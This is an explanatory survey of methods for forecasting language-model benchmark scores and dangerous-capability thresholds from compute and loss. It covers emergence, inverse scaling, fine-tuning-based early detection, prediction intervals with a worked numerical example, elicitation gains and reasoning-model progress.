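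The method requires no training runs, and it gives many more points to fit. With only five models, a steep but smooth rise can look like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested the curves on 30 models trained with more. They forecast scores well on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, two tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. The method also worked for AI agents' scores. In May 2024 the team published its fitted formulas so that they could be tested on later models, and four months later it reported that they had remained accurate for 20 new ones, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

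That result is impressive, but the formulas can't produce a forecast before a model is trained, because they take the model's scores on standard benchmarks as input. Ruan and colleagues clarified this in a later version of the paper. To forecast from compute instead, a developer needs θ and ν for its own recipe, which it can only get by training several models with that recipe.

The Phi models show how much the training recipe can matter. They were trained partly on synthetic text and were far more capable than other models with similar compute, although this comparison leaves out the compute used to generate that text. A forecast for Phi based on a typical model family's trend line would have been much too low. Ruan and colleagues say that their method is better suited to studying post-training than to making decisions about pre-training.

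A developer with a new recipe could still forecast its standard benchmark scores from its own small runs, then use the shared curve, fitted to other people's models, to predict scores on harder tasks. Later observational work has moved away from treating model families separately. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) groups all models with similar pre-training compute, whatever their post-training, and notes that scores within a group can vary widely. Such a group can suggest a plausible range of scores for a new model but not where in that range the model will fall.

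### When the small models score zero

Small models often get nothing right on the tests that matter most, so a link function fitted to their scores could start rising at almost any loss. Marin's Delphi models had this problem with GSM8K, where those below 10^22 FLOP solved at most 2% of the problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delphi forecast avoided this by fitting the link from loss to accuracy on outside models.

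Van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the test easier by giving the models hints. One version shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. The amount of help, H, can go up in small steps, and even weak models begin to score when it is high enough. The team then fits one S-shaped curve, with a floor and a ceiling, to all the scores at once. Its input is

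β₁·log(C) + β₂·H + β₃

In this formula, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Small models with hints can therefore stand in for large models without them, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

The team fitted the version with the stronger model to Delphi runs of at most 10^20 FLOP and used it to predict the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model, a thousandfold extrapolation. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same runs gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including runs of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. The team also applied the two simpler kinds of hint to public model families on competition maths and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from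 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary curve's worst forecast was almost 100% for a model that scored 12%.

These are probably the best published results for forecasting from models that score near zero, but the large models already existed, so the team could see how well its formula worked before settling on it. The forecasts also depended on training several copies of most of the small Delphi models from different random starting points. With one copy at each level of compute, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs worked solutions, so for a dangerous ability such as breaking into a protected network, someone would first have to supply a successful attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of one and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this on safety evaluations.

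Other recent methods have smaller errors on easier problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, and reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws. The method requires some of the model's own scores, so it is more useful during a training run than before one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that nobody had tested the earlier scaling-law methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, where a forecast would be more useful than on school science.

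### Forecasts on the record

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI and Meta published their forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 only alongside the finished models. Marin registered a forecast for Delphi before the training run, but it was for loss rather than task scores.

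The large companies may well make such forecasts privately. When a company reports one afterwards, outsiders can't know how many others it made or how those turned out.

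## Abilities that depart from the forecast

A developer that can predict a model's loss can't always predict its dangerous abilities. Predicting abilities from loss relies on three assumptions, each of which sometimes fails: scores depend on loss in a regular way, small models reveal the shape of the curve, and the trend in small models continues in large ones.

### Emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph of score against training compute, scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above that level. Extrapolating from the flat part would wrongly predict that larger models also do no better than guessing.

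One example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without those changes. It was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

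An ability can appear at different scales in different model families. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to chance at their largest sizes (175 and 137 billion parameters), while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and some design changes may explain the difference. A compute threshold taken from one model family could therefore be too high for the next.

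Some prompting methods also work only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. A developer who tried this on small models and saw no benefit might leave it out of the forecast, and would then underestimate the large model's abilities.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps:

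| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, a smooth rise in its success rate per step from 70% to 90% lifts its success rate on the whole task from about 3% to about 35%. Small tests make this improvement look even more sudden. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times in ten, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all.

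Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, performance jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when measured by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. They also deliberately created jumps in image models that had been improving smoothly, for example by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

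In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions. Both rules are very common, so some of that share is to be expected. LaMDA's results are more convincing evidence that the scoring rule contributes to the jumps. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

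Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says only that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When the harm needs every step

If a harm requires completing every step of a task, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, even though partial credit makes a smoother graph. An intruder who completes eight of the ten steps of a break-in hasn't broken in, so a jump in the all-or-nothing score reflects a real jump in danger.

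The reply suggests a better way to forecast: predict the success rate per step, then calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But this calculation magnifies errors in the per-step forecast. If a developer forecasts 0.8 per step on a ten-step task and the model achieves 0.9, the forecast for the whole task is 11% and the actual success rate is 35%. Attackers can also try more than once, and 50 independent attempts with a 2.8% chance each give a 76% chance of at least one success.

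The steps of a real task also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth. Its average success rate per step is 0.896, which would imply a 33% chance of finishing the task if the steps were equally difficult, but the actual chance is under 5%. If a larger model masters the tenth step, success on the whole task rises to about 90%, but a forecaster who tracks only the average would miss this because the average rises by less than a tenth.

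Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. Wei and colleagues had earlier found, by contrast, that the loss on the correct answer improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while scores were still close to chance, but they noted that this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

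A task can also require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without enough layers. Changing the scoring rule can't remove that requirement, but someone who knew how many layers each difficulty requires could predict when a model would be deep enough.

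Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who trained models of each size from different random starting points. On many tasks, some models of a given size reliably succeeded and others failed completely, with success more common at larger sizes. The 2026 paper found similar randomness in ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. If the same holds for much larger models, developers can at best forecast the probability that some abilities will appear, and a developer who trains only one large model will see only one of the possible outcomes.

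### How wrong answers weaken the forecast

The 2023 paper recommended continuous scores, such as the Brier score, for forecasting. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues found that smoother scores are not necessarily predictable, in the study of multiple-choice tests described in the previous section.

Converting the logarithm of the correct answer's probability into the probability itself does not change the ranking of the models. The link between score and compute weakens at the next step, when the calculation includes the incorrect answer options, and weakens again when it marks each answer right or wrong.

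Even a perfect forecast of the correct answer's probability would not be enough to predict the score, which also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If the correct answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the question right when the other three options have 0.2 each, and wrong when one of them has 0.6. In the data, the probability on wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude among cases with the same probability on the correct one.

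The Brier score didn't help much, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model's answer is marked correct, depending on how close each option's probability is to that of the correct answer. These changes don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question separately, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

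The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters, and the correlations were for individual questions. Successful forecasts of whole benchmarks show that average scores are often predictable enough to be useful.

### How often scores follow a regular trend

Lourie and colleagues reached their figure of 39% by re-examining 46 tasks from a study by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They looked for tasks where the score, plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, was close to a straight line. Only 18 qualified. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, had no clear trend, or stayed flat and then rose in an S-shape.

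The 39% figure somewhat understates how well forecasting can work, because it counts S-shaped tasks as failures. The link functions in the previous section are also S-shaped, so they can handle such a task if some of the small models are already on the rising part of the curve. Other kinds of irregularity are harder to forecast.

The earlier study's title sounds more optimistic because Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work. An average is little help to a developer worried about one particular ability.

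Small changes in setup, such as the text used to measure loss, also altered the trends. One comparison tested models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of web text, using CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when scores were plotted against loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did when the scores were plotted against loss on computer code. Both graphs used the same models and scores.

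Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in both the Gadre study and a later project. In one project, scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction as models improved, while in the other they followed a clean trend. The projects differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the later project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Since all the evidence comes from two projects, whose models may share unknown biases, the 39% is not a reliable estimate of the general rate.

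A more recent overview, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), concludes that careful scoring can reduce such irregularities but not eliminate them. It also cites evidence that loss corresponds well to ability across models that differ in size, architecture and even tokenizer, provided they share the same pre-training data. A change of data would then be the main concern.

### Scores that fall with scale

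Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 datasets of such tasks, collected through a public contest, and proposes four causes. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions, imitate undesirable patterns in its training data, or solve an easier task mixed in with the real one. The worked examples in the prompt may also be correct but misleading.

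In hindsight neglect, one of the contest's tasks, the model reads about a bet and must say whether taking it was a good decision, given what the person knew at the time. The worked examples are misleading because the good bets win and the bad ones lose, so a model can answer correctly by looking only at the outcome. The real question may then describe a bad bet that happened to win. In its GPT-4 paper, which also presented its successful forecasts, OpenAI reported that performance on the task had declined with scale among earlier models and that GPT-4 reversed the trend. It gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

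In U-shaped scaling, scores fall and then rise again. This pattern is particularly bad for a safety forecast because the falling scores look informative and suggest that the ability will be even weaker in the next model. When scores stay flat near zero, a forecaster at least knows that the data contain little information.

An ability can also improve with scale in small models and then decline in larger ones. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) warns that this decline may be sudden, on an established benchmark where smaller models did well. If the ability is a safeguard, such as recognising a false claim, a forecast of further improvement would leave the developer overconfident.

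The problem persists in newer models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on forecasting. For the same outputs, more capable models did better under the Brier score but worse under the continuous ranked probability score, which judges a whole range of predicted values. This decline had not reversed in the most capable models, and the paper attributes it to overcommitment.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems, or 7.7%. The smaller models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the larger ones 41.5%. The paper selected the problems because the smaller models did better on them, which inflates the gap, but 7.7% is still a meaningful share.

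### Fine-tuning small models to see an ability early

If small models score no better than chance, a developer can try to make the ability appear sooner. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, meaning while they were still weaker. The more examples they trained on, the earlier this happened. The team used the formula

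score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pre-training loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

The team fine-tuned partly trained models on different amounts of data, D, and fitted the constants. They then lowered D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model could do the task without fine-tuning.

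They fitted the method to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters and checked it on those with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 nats of the real one on all four benchmarks. They then removed the more advanced of the small models to see how early the forecast would have worked:

| Benchmark | How much more compute the first successful model had |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
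| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

(On GSM8K, one forecast in between narrowly failed.)

A margin of 0.1 nats allows errors that could correspond to more than a doubling of model size. In a separate forecast for Llama 2, the team calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 nats would require increasing the model from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. Many of the predictions were off by less than 0.1 nats.

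The Llama 2 forecast was for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. The team predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on.

Snell and colleagues point out that they could forecast only up to four times the compute, far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast for GPT-4, though OpenAI's small models could already do some of the problems. They also doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for agents, which must combine many skills. They mention deception, biological risks and malicious software as reasons for the research, but they didn't test the method on any of them. Testing it on a dangerous task would require training examples of that task, often a few hundred, and would produce models deliberately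 trained to do it. But the fine-tuned scores would be useful even apart from forecasting, because someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too.

### Measuring how near a model is

Evaluators can also measure how close a model comes to completing a task it still fails. Phuong and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, used this approach in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In the ten-step example, an evaluator could start the model at each step in turn and record its success rate there, which would reveal the one difficult step that the average doesn't show.

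Such a measurement describes the model being tested. To turn it into a forecast, a developer has to predict how quickly each success rate will rise with compute, and check that prediction on a larger model. Starting the model partway through a task also assumes that it could have reached that point on its own and won't find a shorter route.

Researchers may also be able to look for early signs inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with the same configuration and predicted when each would learn induction, roughly the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The sign was the formation of an internal component that draws information from the previous token. The models formed this component in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and it typically formed about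 15% of the training run earlier.

Howe then tried an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. In ten runs where the models could not learn induction, the sign appeared every time, so all ten were false alarms. A rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models. Using the method also requires knowing in advance which ability to look for and how the model carries it out, and nobody has a comparable list of parts to watch for in an ability like breaking into a network.

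## Prediction intervals and the safety margins they imply

A developer deciding whether a training run is safe to start needs to know how far the finished model's score could be from the forecast. If the forecast is 27% and the level of real concern is 50%, the developer needs to know how likely the model is to reach 50%. OpenAI and Meta published no prediction intervals with their forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

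A developer about to train one large model needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the score of a single future model. A confidence interval is a range for the fitted curve, which represents the average score of many models with the same compute and recipe. The prediction interval is always wider, because a single run can land above or below the average even if the forecaster knows the average perfectly.

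People often publish the narrower range by mistake. In the bootstrap, a popular method, the forecaster draws random samples from the small runs, refits the curve to each sample and reports how much the forecasts vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) warns that this captures only the spread of the fit, so it makes a forecast look more certain than it is.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains five models and lets each make 10,000 attempts at a set of hacking tasks:

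| Training compute (FLOP) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.33% |
| 10^21.5 | 2.71% |
| 10^22 | 3.23% |
| 10^22.5 | 3.85% |
| 10^23 | 7.66% |

The developer converts each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. A straight line fitted to the log-odds rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. The residual deviation, which measures how far the five models typically lie from the line, is 0.2. At the planned 10^25 FLOP, the line gives log-odds of −1.0, or a success rate of 27%.

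The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval goes this far above and below the forecast:

half-width = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

Here s is the residual deviation, n is the number of small runs, x is the planned run's compute as a power of ten, and m is the average of that power over the small runs. S adds up the squared distances of the small runs from m, which gives 2.5. The factor t makes up for having estimated the scatter from so few runs. It is 3.18 for five runs and falls towards 1.96 as the number grows. The calculation is

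3.18 × 0.2 × √(1 + 0.2 + 3.6) = 3.18 × 0.2 × √4.8 = 1.39

The log-odds therefore run from −2.39 to 0.39, and the success rate from about 8% to 60%.

The 1 under the root is for the new run's scatter, the 0.2 is for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the 3.6 is for uncertainty about its slope. The slope term is the largest because the planned run is three powers of ten away from the middle of the small runs. Five runs only narrow the slope to between 0.4 and 1.2.

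Leaving out the 1 gives the confidence interval, which runs from 10% to 56%. At this distance the two intervals are nearly the same. With more small runs, the confidence interval would shrink towards a single point, but the prediction interval would never get narrower than about 20% to 35%.

### From the interval to a margin

The developer can also estimate how much compute it could use before a score of 50% becomes plausible. The central forecast reaches 50% at 10^26.25 FLOP, but the upper end of the interval reaches it at about 10^24.66, so the cautious limit is about 40 times lower. The planned run of 10^25 FLOP exceeds that limit, even though its central forecast is only 27%.

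A factor of 40 is much larger than the fourfold and sixfold steps in developers' safety policies. The lower end of the interval doesn't reach 50% until about 10^30.7 FLOP, so these five runs provide very little information about when models will gain the ability.

The size of the margin depends on how much risk the developer accepts. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of a score above its upper end. If the developer accepts a 5% chance, the factor falls from 40 to about 19. More small runs also help. Assuming the slope and scatter come out the same, the results would be:

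| Small runs | 95% interval at 10^25 FLOP | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 8% to 60% | 40 times |
| The five plus one at 10^24 FLOP | 13% to 46% | 13 times |
| Each of the five run twice | 14% to 45% | 11 times |

Repeating the five runs takes only about a seventh of the compute of the run at 10^24 FLOP and, by the formula, gives a slightly smaller margin. But the formula is valid only if the line stays straight, and only the larger run can test whether it does.

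### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only some of the ways a forecast can go wrong:

| Source of error | Does the formula cover it? |
|---|---|
| Noise between runs | Yes, if large runs are as noisy as small ones |
| Few points | Yes |
| Wrong curve | Only the part that shows up as scatter among the small runs |
| Wrong link function | No |
| Changed recipe | No |
| Better elicitation | No |

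The noise between runs can itself be hard to estimate. Bryant and Liu examined a public set of runs that included some repeats with the same model size and data. Most repeats gave similar losses, with a median spread of 0.027 nats, but in three cases the spread was between 0.17 and 0.36 nats. A developer whose few small runs happened to give similar losses would underestimate the scatter. Testing a model with few attempts adds more noise. With 500 attempts instead of 10,000, the smallest model in the example would succeed about seven times, and chance would typically shift its log-odds by about 0.4, twice the residual deviation.

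The choice of curve can matter as much as the noise. Three different curves fit the five invented runs about equally well, each with an R² of about 0.93:

| Curve | Forecast at 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (the success rate grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute) | 32% | 10^25.6 FLOP |
| Logistic curve (the one used above) | 27% | 10^26.25 FLOP |
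| Probit curve (an S-shape based on the normal distribution) | 21% | 10^27.3 FLOP |

At 10^25 FLOP, all three forecasts fall well inside the interval. But the compute at which they reach 50% differs by more than a factor of 50, and the data give no reason to prefer one curve over the others.

The link function can be wrong in the same way. A developer who puts the forecast loss into the link function as if it were a measurement also ignores the uncertainty in that forecast.

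A forecast also holds only for models trained with the recipe of the small runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested standard curves that predict task scores from loss. The curves had about four times as much error on models with different data, sizes and architectures as on new runs of the original recipe, even though the test supplied the true loss.

Elicitation can cause an error just as large. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent program on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and it solved about 33% of the problems. The best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%, a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. In the invented example, the same gain would raise the forecast from 27% to 55%, equivalent to a 32-fold increase in compute.

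### Backtesting and coverage

Backtesting checks how well a method would have predicted past results. The forecaster fits the curve without the more recent or higher-compute runs, then compares its predictions with the results of those runs. This can expose errors that a close fit hides. Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla law to Farseer, a public set of 400 runs, and found a typical error of 0.9%. When they left out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute and predicted them, the error was 2.2%. A prediction interval based on the 0.9% figure would have been much too narrow.

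Coverage is the share of actual results that fall inside the predicted intervals. A method for producing 95% intervals should have coverage of about 95%, but checking this takes many forecasts. If the true coverage were only 80%, there would still be an 11% chance that the first ten results all fell inside their intervals. A developer that trains one or two very large models a year would need a long time to notice the shortfall. Testing each model on many benchmarks adds less evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests, because an unusually good model will probably beat its forecast on several of them at once.

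High coverage is worthless if the intervals are too wide, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the true score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores for existing models, therefore reports the median width of its 80% intervals alongside their coverage. The intervals narrowed as the method used more known scores from the same benchmark.

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks. Pimpale and colleagues summarise David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) as finding that, on BIG-Bench, training compute could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. This is partly because errors cancel out. If forecasts for 20 tasks were each typically off by 15 points, and the errors were independent, the forecast of the average score would typically be off by only about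 3.4 points. An interval for the average would therefore be far too narrow for any one task.

### Methods that estimate the range directly

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticised earlier work on extrapolating scaling laws for not estimating uncertainty. Its method trains a neural network on simulated curves. Given the results of real runs, the network produces a probability distribution over how the curve might continue. Several other recent papers describe methods that also produce ranges, and some report how often the actual results fell within them.

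Bryant and Liu use conformal prediction, which builds the interval from a method's own past errors. They sort the runs by compute, fit their law to the 40% that used the least, predict the loss of those that used more, and record the errors. They repeat this, raising the cutoff by five percentage points each time, until it passes 85%. For a 90% interval, they drop the highest and lowest 5% of errors and apply the remaining range to the new forecast. If the law had consistently predicted too high a loss, the whole interval would shift down, so the method can correct for some of the error from a wrong curve.

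The method needs at least 19 recorded errors to produce a 90% interval, so the five invented runs would be too few. It also assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, which is reasonable for a run slightly larger than the rest but much less so for one with 100 times the compute. Bryant and Liu tried it on seven large Farseer runs, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The Chinchilla law overestimated the loss and had a wide interval, while their own law predicted the loss closely with a narrow interval. Their intervals are for loss, so a developer would still have to add the uncertainty of the link function.

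*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* estimates ranges for task scores by training a network to predict several percentiles of a model's future score. The training penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. For the 90th percentile, a score above the prediction is penalized nine times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the prediction up until only about a tenth of scores exceed it. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of scores, and it came close at 77.6%, but the network was given the first 20% of each training run before making its predictions.

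The upper end of the range matters most in a safety decision. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates it with a curve that 98% of models with a given pre-training compute should not exceed. The paper fitted this curve to the models of one period and tested it on those of the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. Even a two-point shortfall matters, because it means that 4% of models exceed the curve, twice as many as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The test covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had used, so it did not check extrapolation to larger amounts.

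On difficult competition maths, newer models exceeded the curve more often than they should have. In a separate fit in the same paper, the estimated upper limit on these problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. An upper bound based on compute can therefore go out of date even when the compute stays the same.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calculates 95% prediction intervals for models on a public leaderboard. It gives each model family a set of hidden abilities, adds the effects of model size and training data, and lets the scores vary randomly around the result. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score, but they were wide on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). Most of the width came from variation between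 models that the formula could not explain, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much. In the invented example, by contrast, most of the width came from uncertainty about the slope, which more runs would help reduce.

### The record of dated forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best score that any model would reach by a given date, rather than the result of one planned training run. Outsiders can check this kind of forecast, which is an advantage.

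They first backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted scores directly. Others first predicted either a measure of general ability, based on the work of Ruan and colleagues, or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The typical errors for the best models, in percentage points, were:

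| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General ability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Both two-step methods forecast better from release date than from compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. They acknowledge that the test is weak because some periods lasted only two months. It offers little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

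They then used release date and Chatbot Arena ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models, to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. One set of forecasts assumed their own simple agent, and the other assumed the best public agents:

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
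| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the SWE-bench figures are 55% and 85%.)

The best published scores on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 were around 81%, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. That error is respectable for a forecast made about a year ahead, and it is within the range of errors in the backtest. The forecast for the simple agent is harder to judge from these scores, because that agent was allowed only 50 messages per problem.

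Even the six-point error may not mean much. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of these roughly 82 problems but solved everything else would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, and nobody can tell from the score alone how far this offsets the faulty tests.

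Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a forecast tied to a date is a claim about one version of a measurement. He uses the example of time horizon, which the organisation METR uses to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that a tenfold difference between two systems on the old version corresponded to about a 16-fold difference on the new one. The same forecast could therefore be right on one version and wrong on the other.

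Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, so even the one spanning nearly eight years leaves out some of the uncertainty, including any change in how developers train models. Their data came mostly from models that had improved through more pre-training, and they warned that models able to reason at length before answering might progress faster than forecast.

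Human experts have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A developer whose past forecasts were mostly too low should raise both its next forecast and the upper limit of the interval, because widening the interval equally in both directions is a poor way to correct an error that usually goes one way.

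## Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and inference compute

Forecasts based on pre-training compute miss much of what current models can do, because developers now get a large share of that ability from later stages. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, treats o1 as GPT-4o with extra reasoning training and estimates that this added less than 20% to the training compute. Yet o1 did far better than GPT-4o on maths and science questions. A forecast from pre-training compute alone would have predicted roughly the same scores for both models.

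Overall progress also sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though that doesn't prove they caused it. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

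### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after pre-training. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. The estimate takes four steps:

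1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step uses a curve that relates score to compute, so any error in the curve causes an error in the result. In the invented hacking example from the previous section, better elicitation improved the score as much as a 32-fold increase in compute. But the slope of the curve, estimated from five small runs, was so uncertain that the same improvement could be equivalent to anything from 10 to 1,000 times the compute.

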